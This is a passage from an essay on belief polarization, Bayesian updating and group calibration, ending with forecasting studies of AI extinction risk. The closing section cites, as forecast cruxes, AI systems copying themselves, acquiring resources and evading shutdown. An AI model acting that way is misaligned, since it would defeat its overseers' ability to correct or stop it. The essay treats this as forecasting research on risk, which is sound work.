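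Some individuals may polarize even when the average does not. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally pushes people from a moderate view to a more extreme one. They distinguished this from a shift from neutral to moderate, in which people are only forming an opinion.

The same distinction matters outside the laboratory. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives the example of the 2018 US Senate hearing where Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified. Between polls taken before and after the hearing, the share of Americans who believed Ford rose from 32% to 45%, and the share who believed Kavanaugh rose from 26% to 33%. The paper presents this as polarization. But the share who were unsure fell from 42% to 22%, which accounts for both increases, so the polls are consistent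 with nobody having become more confident in a view they already held.

### Looking for backlash with a control group

The 1979 experiment also had no control group. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so nobody could tell what their views would have been without it. In three experiments, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different evidence and looked for backlash. They define backlash as a change in the direction opposite to the evidence, compared with what the person would have thought without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so they compared group averages, separately for people who had started on each side of the issue.

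In June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented study of gun laws. Evidence linking strict laws to more gun deaths reduced support for stricter laws by about 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them, but had no clear effect on people who were already opposed. On a broader index of gun policy views, the evidence made almost no difference to either side.

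The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against raising it named a figure about $1.70 lower than similar people who watched one video from each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favour named a figure about $0.60 higher, although this estimate was less certain.

For the third experiment, Guess and Coppock adapted the death penalty materials and gave people different combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive studies. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports 686 participants. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two studies for it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Attitudes to capital punishment moved less, by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

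Of the 24 main estimates across the three experiments, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. This is good evidence that backlash is not the normal response, but the estimates are averages, so a minority could still have moved the other way. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions were more spread out after one of the mixed pairs of videos than after neutral ones. Backlash would cause this, but so would differences in how much the videos persuaded people.

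### Searching harder for flaws

Even if hardening is uncommon, it may sometimes be reasonable. *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (Kelly, 2008) contrasts two ways of resisting unwelcome evidence. A dogmatist who believes that capital punishment deters murder concludes that any evidence against this must be misleading, and ignores it. This is unreasonable, partly because the dogmatist's conclusion depends on which evidence happened to come first. But according to the psychological research Kelly drew on, people examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. They often find real flaws, and a real flaw is a good reason to discount a study, whatever made the reader look for it.

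People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than a neighbouring state without it. A supporter credits the death penalty and stops there, while an opponent looks for another cause and thinks of a plausible one. Kelly argues that how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows of, so the opponent should now treat the comparison as weaker evidence that the death penalty reduces murder than the supporter does. Although they have the same data, their evidence differs in the broad sense that includes the explanations each has thought of.

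However, Kelly adds that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it. To see how large the correction can be, suppose half of all studies have a hidden flaw that makes their result no better than a coin toss, while sound studies reach the right answer 80% of the time. A careful check always finds the flaw. A reader who is 80% confident in a claim reads one study supporting it and one opposing it, but checks only the opposing one.

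An unchecked study reaches the right answer 65% of the time, so the reader should multiply their odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, for the favourable study. If the check finds a flaw in the unfavourable study, the reader's credence should rise from 0.8 to 0.88. If it finds none, the reader should also divide the odds by 4, which lowers their credence to 0.65. The check finds a flaw in about 65% of such cases, so the reader's average credence stays at 0.8. Checking one side more closely does not harm a reader's calibration if they remember that they have not checked the other side.

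The harm comes from treating the unchecked study as sound. The reader then raises their credence from 0.8 to 0.94 after finding a flaw and keeps it at 0.8 after finding none, so mixed evidence can only strengthen the belief or leave it unchanged. If the initial 0.8 was calibrated, the reader ends with an average credence of 0.89 in claims that are true 80% of the time.

Kelly's argument does not require polarization to be common, although the 2008 paper treated it as well established. In a later abstract, *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, Kelly says the earlier work relied on the best psychological account then available, and revisits the question in light of newer research.

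### Different background beliefs

In Kelly's account, two people diverge because they process evidence differently. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) proved in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can diverge even if both follow Bayes' rule exactly and agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be in every possible situation.

By Bayes' rule, data D raise a person's odds on a claim H if this ratio is above 1 and lower them if it is below 1:

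P(D | H true) / P(D | H false).

If the data depend only on whether H is true, two people who agree on these probabilities have the same ratio. Both must then become more confident or both less, whatever their starting points, so they can neither polarize nor move towards each other from opposite sides. But suppose the data also depend on some background fact V. Then

P(D | H) = Σᵥ P(D | H, V = v) · P(V = v | H),

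and two people who disagree about V can have ratios on opposite sides of 1. The proof covers all the ways of connecting H, D and one further variable, provided nothing else depends on the data. Contrary movement is possible only if some background belief affects what the data mean without doing so through H itself.

Jern and colleagues apply this to the capital punishment experiment. In their example, Alice gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the death penalty deters murder, but only 0.2 to the claim that most experts think it does. Bob gives 0.2 to the first claim and 0.8 to the second. Both assume that if the experts are right, 90% of studies support the truth, and that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes each study equally likely to support either side.

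They then read one study on each side. The chance of getting those two results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so the conflict is evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice believes the experts reject deterrence, so her probability that deterrence works rises from 0.8 to 0.88. Bob believes the experts accept it, so his falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

The paper claims only that the Stanford students could have reasoned like this, and that nobody can rule it out without knowing their background beliefs. Following Bayes' rule does not make Alice and Bob calibrated. They disagree sharply about what experts think, which they could look up. Once they agreed about that, the same two studies would shift both their beliefs in the same direction.

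Jern and colleagues also tested whether people respond in this way. They told 417 people that a patient had one of four fictional diseases, two in each of two classes, and asked how sure they were of the class. Participants then saw two test results that favoured different classes. For some, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to a rare one. These participants should have dismissed the result for the rare disease and become surer of the class they already favoured. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of these participants became surer, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only the classes.

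Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated this with 314 people and found a smaller difference, 45% against 31%. An ideal reasoner's certainty would have risen from 0.65 to 0.83, but the average change in people's certainty hardly differed from the control group's. In a further study with 1,206 people, telling some of them that one of the answers would raise their taxes had no significant effect on how they revised their beliefs. In both studies, people's answers best matched a model of someone who can consider only two possibilities at a time. People with such limits polarized less than perfect Bayesians would have.

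Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, objects that such accounts explain why people diverge but not why they do so predictably. Someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect to become more confident, because their present credence equals the average of the credences they might have later. Two conflicting studies would raise Alice's credence to 0.88, but two studies that agree would leave it at 0.75 on average, and before she reads anything her expected credence is still 0.8. People can often predict which way their views will move, for instance when they join a like-minded group. If they expect to become surer and will not lower their confidence to allow for it, they are not following Bayes' rule.

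### When a denial raises confidence

The background belief that matters most in an argument is how far to trust the other person. Suppose you hold a claim at 0.9 and a source denies it. You think there is a 40% chance that the source is reliable and right 80% of the time, and a 60% chance that it is unreliable and right only 20% of the time. The probabilities of a denial are

- if the claim is true: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56
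- if the claim is false: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Your odds were 9 to 1. The denial multiplies them by 0.56/0.44, which gives about 11.5 to 1, so the disagreement raises your credence from 0.90 to about 0.92.

This happens only because you expect the source to be right 44% of the time overall, which is worse than chance. If you expect a source to be right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false, its denial multiplies your odds that the claim is true by (1 − r)/r, which is above 1 only when r is below 0.5. When r is 0.5, the source is uninformative and you stay at 0.9. You should also stay at 0.9 if the source would have denied the claim whether or not it was true. So if you suspect that opponents always defend their own side, you have a reason to ignore their denials, but not to become more confident.

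Being right only 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions is hard, since guessing gives 50%. A source that did this would be as useful as one that was right 80% of the time, because you could believe the opposite of whatever it said. Someone who wrongly assumes that a source is worse than chance becomes overconfident. If the source above is right 60% of the time, and your 0.9 was calibrated, then 86% of the claims it denies are true, but you give them a probability of 0.92.

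Denials from a source you trust at first can also come to strengthen your beliefs. Suppose you start with a 60% chance that the source is reliable, and so expect it to be right 56% of the time. If it denies a claim you hold at 0.9, your credence in the claim falls to 0.88. Because you were fairly sure of the claim, the denial also lowers your probability that the source is reliable from 60% to 35%, and you now expect it to be right only 41% of the time. If it then denies an unrelated claim that you also hold at 0.9, your credence in that claim rises to 0.93. This can happen only if you think the source might do worse than guessing, because otherwise you would never expect it to be right less than half the time.

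### Communities that stop listening

In 2018, the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall published a model of a community whose members all distrust those who disagree with them. Each agent repeatedly chooses between a familiar treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is slightly better. Agents who think the new treatment is better use it and share their results honestly. The others keep using the familiar treatment, which produces no new information. Agents give less weight to data the further the sender's credence is from their own, and beyond a certain distance they ignore it. If they all trusted one another's data fully, they would tend to end up agreeing, usually on the better treatment.

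Suppose this distance is 0.5. A sceptic with credence 0.3 that the new treatment is better still learns from users whose credence is 0.6. But successful results raise the users' confidence, and if it passes 0.8 before the sceptic has moved, the sceptic stops listening. Some sceptics are persuaded in time and others are not, so the community splits into two stable camps. More data from the users cannot help, because the remaining sceptics ignore it. Freeborn and colleagues note that models of this kind can leave a community polarized indefinitely.

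In this version, the sceptics treat distant agents as uninformative, so their beliefs don't change. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which agents treat data from distant agents as evidence for the opposite conclusion, as in the example of the denial that raises confidence. The sceptics then become increasingly certain that the new treatment is worse. In a 2021 paper, the two philosophers gave agents several unrelated questions and found that distrust over one question could carry over to others, producing factions that disagreed about all of them.

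A model shows that distrust is enough to split a community, but not that distrust explains any actual split. Guess and Coppock's experiments on gun control and capital punishment do not settle whether it does, because they presented the evidence as coming from researchers, not from known opponents.

### Arguments that change minds online

Freeborn and colleagues studied arguments between people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a badge to replies that change it. Their data covered 3,051 posts and about 293,000 comments. They used language models to label replies by strategy and tested which strategies were associated with earning a badge. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn one. Replies that challenged the poster's assumptions or changed the subject were less likely to earn one, and those that appealed to logic and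 evidence were slightly less likely.

The paper suggests that a direct challenge touches on the background beliefs on which two people differ, while a concession makes the speaker seem more trustworthy. That would fit the distrust calculation, in which an argument can persuade only a listener who expects the speaker to be right more often than chance. But the study found only correlations, and people may concede more readily to posters who are already wavering. A missing badge also does not mean the poster became more convinced. The badges record persuasion, not accuracy, so they cannot show whether the posters' new opinions were better calibrated than their old ones.

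Predicting who would change their mind was also hard. The researchers asked two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, for the probability that an unfinished discussion would end in a badge. Their Brier scores were 0.282 and 0.312, both worse than always forecasting 50%. Rescaling the forecasts improved the scores to 0.236 and 0.238, still slightly worse than the study's reference forecast.

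### When disagreement moderates, does nothing or reinforces

For a person who follows Bayes' rule, the effect of a bare denial on their credence depends on how often they expect the source to be right. In the table, the person starts with a credence of 0.9.

| Expected reliability of the source | Credence after its denial | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.69 | Moderates |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.86 | Moderates |
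| Right 50% of the time, or certain to deny the claim | 0.90 | None |
| Right 44% of the time | 0.92 | Reinforces |
| Right 20% of the time | 0.97 | Reinforces |

Disagreement also doesn't change a person's view if they have stopped listening or if they already knew about it, since they should have taken it into account before. Exchanging evidence, and not only verdicts, usually moderates people's views if they judge both sides' evidence equally strictly and agree on what it would mean. The exchange can reinforce their views even without distrust, either because they check only the unwelcome evidence and treat the rest as sound, or because they learn something from the conflict itself about a background fact on which the two sides differ.

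How calibrated people are after any of these responses depends on whether their assumptions about the source are true. They could test those assumptions by checking how often the source has been right before, but on a question like whether capital punishment deters crime, neither side has a record of settled answers to check.

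## Human groups that discuss before they answer

Psychologists have used questions whose answers are easy to look up, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, to test whether discussion makes groups more accurate and whether it raises their confidence more than it should.

### Thousands of people in groups of five

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest of these experiments, held at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. An audience of 5,180 people first worked alone to estimate eight quantities, including the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who recorded the answers and stayed out of the discussion. The groups discussed four of the eight questions and had one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight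 questions again alone.

The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete records, which included 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates.

The average of four group answers could be more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. If most people guess too low, the average is too low however many people there are. Discussion made the groups' answers less biased than the averages of their members' initial estimates. It also brought the estimates within each group closer together and moved the groups' answers further apart. Since the groups had not talked to each other, some of their remaining errors cancelled out when their answers were averaged.

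One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five initial estimates, and two groups' answers were no more accurate than the average of ten. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Still, individuals' revised estimates had 31% less error. People from the same group now gave similar answers, so it was better to take each estimate from a different group. This reduced the error by a further 26% on average, and five such estimates were enough to beat the whole audience's initial average.

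A second chance to answer doesn't explain the improvement, because it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the four questions that the groups had not discussed. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. The researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students and asked them how their groups had reached their answers. On average, the students rated sharing arguments and reasoning together at 7.7 out of 10, well above averaging their estimates. Other researchers have since replicated the main result in several settings.

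These results show how accurate participants were, not how well calibrated. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10, but a 7 did not mean a 70% chance of being right. A minute's reasoning can also help with the questions they were asked, and few people have a position to defend on them. In contrast, forecasters have debated the risks of AI at length without converging.

### Seeing estimates without hearing reasons

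In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let people see each other's estimates but not talk. They put 144 students in Zurich into sessions of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for getting close to the truth. Between attempts, they saw the average of the 12 estimates on two of the questions, all 12 estimates on another two, and nothing on the other two.

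When students saw other people's estimates, their own converged, but the group's average got hardly any closer to the truth. The relation between these two results follows from an identity. If the estimates are x₁ to xₙ, their average is x̄ and the true value is T, then

(x̄ − T)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Krüger's formula for how much averaging improves a forecast is based on the same identity.

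Suppose a tower is 300 metres tall and three people guess 220, 320 and 420. Their average is 320, which is off by 20 metres, while the individual guesses are off by 73 metres on average. If each person moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 270, 320 and 370. The individual guesses are then off by 40 metres on average, but the group's average is still off by 20. If they instead move nine-tenths of the way, the guesses become 310, 320 and 330, and the true height lies outside their range.

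Lorenz and colleagues observed a milder version of this. After people saw others' estimates, the truth lay about one place further from the middle of the 12 ranked estimates. An outsider who takes a narrow range as a sign of accuracy would therefore be more misled after the exchange than before.

The students also rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last estimates. Those who saw other people's estimates gained significantly more confidence than those who did not. The researchers treat this gain as unjustified because the group had not become more accurate. But the students were rating their own estimates, and these had improved on average, since the identity implies that members' average error must fall when diversity falls and the group's error stays the same. Some of the extra confidence was therefore justified, though we cannot tell from a six-point scale whether confidence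 rose too much.

The averages that students saw were also poor information, because a few enormous guesses could dominate them. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, and the students' first guesses averaged 838. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight and was 174 here, but they showed the students the ordinary average. Even so, the group's error fell slightly after students saw these averages, probably because most guesses were too low and the inflated average pulled them up.

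The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In Buenos Aires, too, a single group's answer was no better than an average of five independent guesses, and most of the benefit came from combining groups that had not influenced each other. But exchanging reasons seems to help more than exchanging numbers. Minson and colleagues (2011) had pairs of people reach joint estimates, either by discussion or by exchanging numerical bids. Both methods improved accuracy, and discussion improved it more. People also gained more by asking what their partner's estimate was based on than by explaining their own. Long-term dance partners' estimates of their own performance scores did not improve, because both partners were too optimistic.

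*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the Zurich results with a mathematical model and concluded that whether social influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and accurate the initial estimates are. Becker and colleagues found in 2019 that social influence made partisan crowds more accurate and less polarized on politically charged questions, according to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study of people and models judging AI debates.

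### Why talking makes people surer

Talking can also make people more confident when they learn little from it. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies in which people who interacted with others became more confident without making correspondingly better decisions. If their added confidence had come from useful information, their decisions should have improved too. The results best fitted the explanation that people have to justify their choices to others, and become surer of a choice by building a case for it.

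A pair's confidence in an agreed answer can make the pair harder to correct. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Minson in which pairs and individuals made estimates, saw other people's, and could then revise their own. The pairs gave other people's estimates too little weight, and any advantage they had at first disappeared after the revisions. Their estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had adjusted them more toward other people's.

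Confidence also affects whose answer a group adopts. Koriat (2015) compared real pairs with "virtual" pairs, in which a computer chose the answer of whichever person was more confident. This rule did better than the better member of the pair on questions that most people get right, but worse than the worse member on questions that most people get wrong. Real discussion strengthened both effects. Koriat attributes this pattern to people feeling confident in answers that most others would also give, right or wrong. A group that follows its most confident member therefore does worst on questions with a popular wrong answer, and it cannot tell from confidence which questions those are.

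Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) looked for a way to predict which groups would benefit from discussion. They studied 969 face-to-face discussions in which 211 teams estimated distances, historical dates, stock prices and other quantities. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate. The answers after discussion were sometimes more accurate than the average of the members' initial answers and sometimes less. Discussion tended to help when the more accurate members had started out more confident than the less accurate ones.

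The researchers call this collective calibration, but it is closer to discrimination, because it depends on whether confidence separates the better estimates from the worse ones. Suppose the most accurate of three members is 90% confident and the other two are 70% confident, and all three are 20 points too high. They are badly calibrated, but they can still tell from their confidence whom to listen to. If all three are equally confident, they have to find the best answer by argument alone, even if each person's confidence is right on average.

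### Agreement among advisers who are not independent

Agreement makes people more confident even when they know it means little. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt, then showed them three other people's estimates. A heading said either that these were drawn at random from a pool of 100 or, on half the trials, that they were the ones closest to the participant's own estimate. Participants could then revise their estimates, with money at stake on their accuracy.

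Participants in one study made more accurate estimates after seeing random opinions than after seeing opinions selected to agree with them, but they were more confident after seeing the selected ones. According to passages quoted in *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a blog post about the study, the selected opinions raised confidence above its initial level and the random ones did not. Participants also chose to bet on their accuracy more often after the selected opinions, in 58% of cases against 42%.

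The selected opinions were very little evidence that the estimate was good, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 30% of the pool would be close to your estimate if it were good, but only 10% if it were bad. Three random opinions would all be close with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 in the good case and 0.1³ = 0.001 in the bad one, so seeing this should multiply the odds that your estimate is good by 27. But if somebody picks the three closest opinions from 100, the chance that all three are close is over 99% even if your estimate is bad, so the odds should hardly change.

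The participants made the opposite mistake with the random opinions. Their revised estimates were better, but they became no more confident because the opinions often conflicted. Disagreement among independent advisers can look like a lack of information when it is only the result of several honest attempts at a hard question.

Yousif and colleagues (2019) found a similar error in a preregistered study. People trusted a claim as much when several reports all relied on one source as when the reports relied on several independent sources. They did so even just after saying that independent sources were more believable. Telling people that a consensus rests on one source may therefore not stop it from raising their confidence.

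### Reasons against one's own answer

People can also look for objections on their own. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, measured calibration directly. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and asked how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. The volunteers simply answered ten of the questions, but for another ten they first wrote down all the reasons they could find for and against each answer.

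Listing reasons reduced overconfidence from 9.1 points to 2.8. People became somewhat less confident and got more answers right. The Brier score improved from 0.246, hardly better than saying 50% every time, to 0.209. A 0.017 drop in the score's calibration term accounted for nearly half of the improvement. The rest came from higher accuracy and better resolution, although neither gain was statistically significant by itself.

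Another experiment with 200 people tested which reasons mattered. Everyone answered some questions normally. On the others, they chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table gives the results without and with the written reasons.

| Reasons written | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
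| All reasons, before choosing | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One opposing reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, probably because people already think of such reasons on their own. Writing an opposing reason significantly improved calibration, lowering the calibration error by 0.006. Writing one of each lowered the error by the same amount, but to the researchers' surprise this improvement was not significant, so the difference between these two conditions may be chance. However, another 44 people who wrote a reason for each possible answer before choosing did not improve either. Koriat and colleagues noticed that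 when people gave both kinds of reason, the opposing one often only qualified the supporting one.

Even people who wrote down every reason they could find relied mainly on the reasons for their chosen answer. Their confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason they gave for that answer, and at zero with the strength of the first reason they gave for the alternative. Listing objections seems to have lowered their confidence overall, without making it depend on how good the objections were.

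The result also does not fit easily with Heath and Gonzalez's explanation that justifying a choice makes people surer of it. If that were so, writing down a supporting reason should have raised their confidence, but it did not. Perhaps justification has this effect only when there is someone to convince, or when it is longer than one sentence.

The method does not always work. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty et al., 2010) reports a study in which lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. Those who first had to give reasons why they might fail were no better calibrated than the others. Unlike the volunteers in 1980, who were answering quiz questions, the lawyers had a stake in the result and were predicting events they could influence.

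### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A group can hear objections from a member who really disagrees or ask someone to argue as a devil's advocate. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment that preceded the 2001 comparison of real dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. Everyone favoured a low amount. Each participant then read messages that the researchers had written in advance, in which two of the others agreed with the participant and one argued for a high amount. The dissenter's arguments were the same for everyone, but some participants believed that this person really held the view, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's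 advocate.

Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending the position they already held.

Listeners have good reason to give a real dissenter more weight, since a sincere opinion is itself evidence, but this cannot fully explain the 2001 results. Even a devil's advocate known to believe the assigned view helped less than a real dissenter, although the listeners heard the same arguments and knew as much about the speaker's opinion. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently when they know someone is playing a role, partly because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

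The experiments do not establish that people who know AI systems were assigned sides will spend the debate defending their initial views, which is the worry about assigning sides. They counted thoughts and solutions, not correct answers or calibrated judgments. The listeners also belonged to a majority whose view was being challenged, whereas a judge who has no opinion yet has no view to defend. Experiments on people also cannot show whether language models treat assigned opponents differently.

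Assigned dissent may also be better than no dissent. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites two reviews which found that devil's advocacy and similar techniques improve group decisions, though perhaps only because they give the discussion more structure. Assigned and authentic dissent can work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) studied groups of three that divided money between two options over several rounds. Groups whose members had preferred different options were less inclined to keep investing in a losing one when they used a devil's advocate.

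A group with several opinions is more likely to contain the right one, so Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether real disagreement improves decisions even when no member starts with the right answer. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates and gave each member facts the others lacked, so that a group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups in which everyone initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed succeeded significantly more often, even when all three members initially preferred wrong candidates. They did better still when one member already preferred the best candidate. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. The groups that disagreed did better mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

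An earlier experiment of this kind, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, found no such benefit. Groups chose correctly 83% of the time when every member had all the information, but only 18% of the time when it was divided among them. Giving members information that favoured different wrong candidates did not help. Only 12% of these groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups whose information favoured the same wrong candidate. However, this method did not reliably make members disagree, whereas the 2006 experiment controlled their preferences more directly.

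Neither experiment measured calibration, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Janet Sniezek as finding that groups whose members disagreed before discussion were less overconfident than groups whose members agreed.

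## Forecasters who argued about AI risk and did not converge

The groups in these experiments mostly talked briefly about questions whose answers the researchers knew. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute instead gave 169 people four months to argue about forecasts of dangers to humanity, including some forecasts that nobody can score for decades. About half were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related threats. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few of them changed their minds during this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even though it paid people for persuading others.

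Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another debate, after which everyone forecast again. The prizes rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored soon enough to reward their accuracy, a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had raised before the tournament in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The institute therefore tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

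The two sides disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Some participants and readers blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and never getting to know a dozen teammates who mostly used anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

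### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study to find out whether closer contact would help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

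The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk beforehand. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The rest of the discussion took place on a forum, where moderators stepped in when it became combative.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

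| Probability of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, so their median rose while their mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one.

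Much of this small shift may have had nothing to do with the debate. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six who became less worried credited that response. Only one of the other three cited something that might have come up in the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate, so it cannot separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

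The participants seemed to understand each other. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and the concerned group attributed all three arguments to them. The sceptics correctly listed the concerned group's arguments as the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (the alignment problem), and commercial pressure to be careless.

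The concerned group argued that survival would also require many things to go right, but a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that this argument was missing from the sceptics' account. It is a direct reply to the sceptics' first argument, since each side thinks the other's outcome requires a long chain of events. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence of mutual understanding moderate, which seems right, because someone can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

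### Cruxes and their value

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. A question is a poor crux if someone would change their mind only after an event they think is extremely unlikely. The researchers therefore ranked questions by the expected size of the change in a forecast once the answer was known.

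For one person, they called this the value of information (VOI). If U is an AI catastrophe by 2100 and c is a yes to the crux question, then

VOI = P(c) · KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) · KL(P(U | not c), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new credence q is from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interpret a question's value as the improvement in forecasting score that a person expects from learning the answer. They express this value as a percentage of the value of the best possible question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe happens.

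Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI showed this and fall to 15.7% if it did not. The question would then have about 2% of the maximum value, similar to the concerned group's highest-ranked questions.

The researchers calculated how much settling a question would be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. The two may also disagree about the chance of a yes, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. By this measure, the best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would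 be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

An invented pair, with numbers close to the group medians, shows why the effect is so small.

| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe, now | After a yes | After a no |
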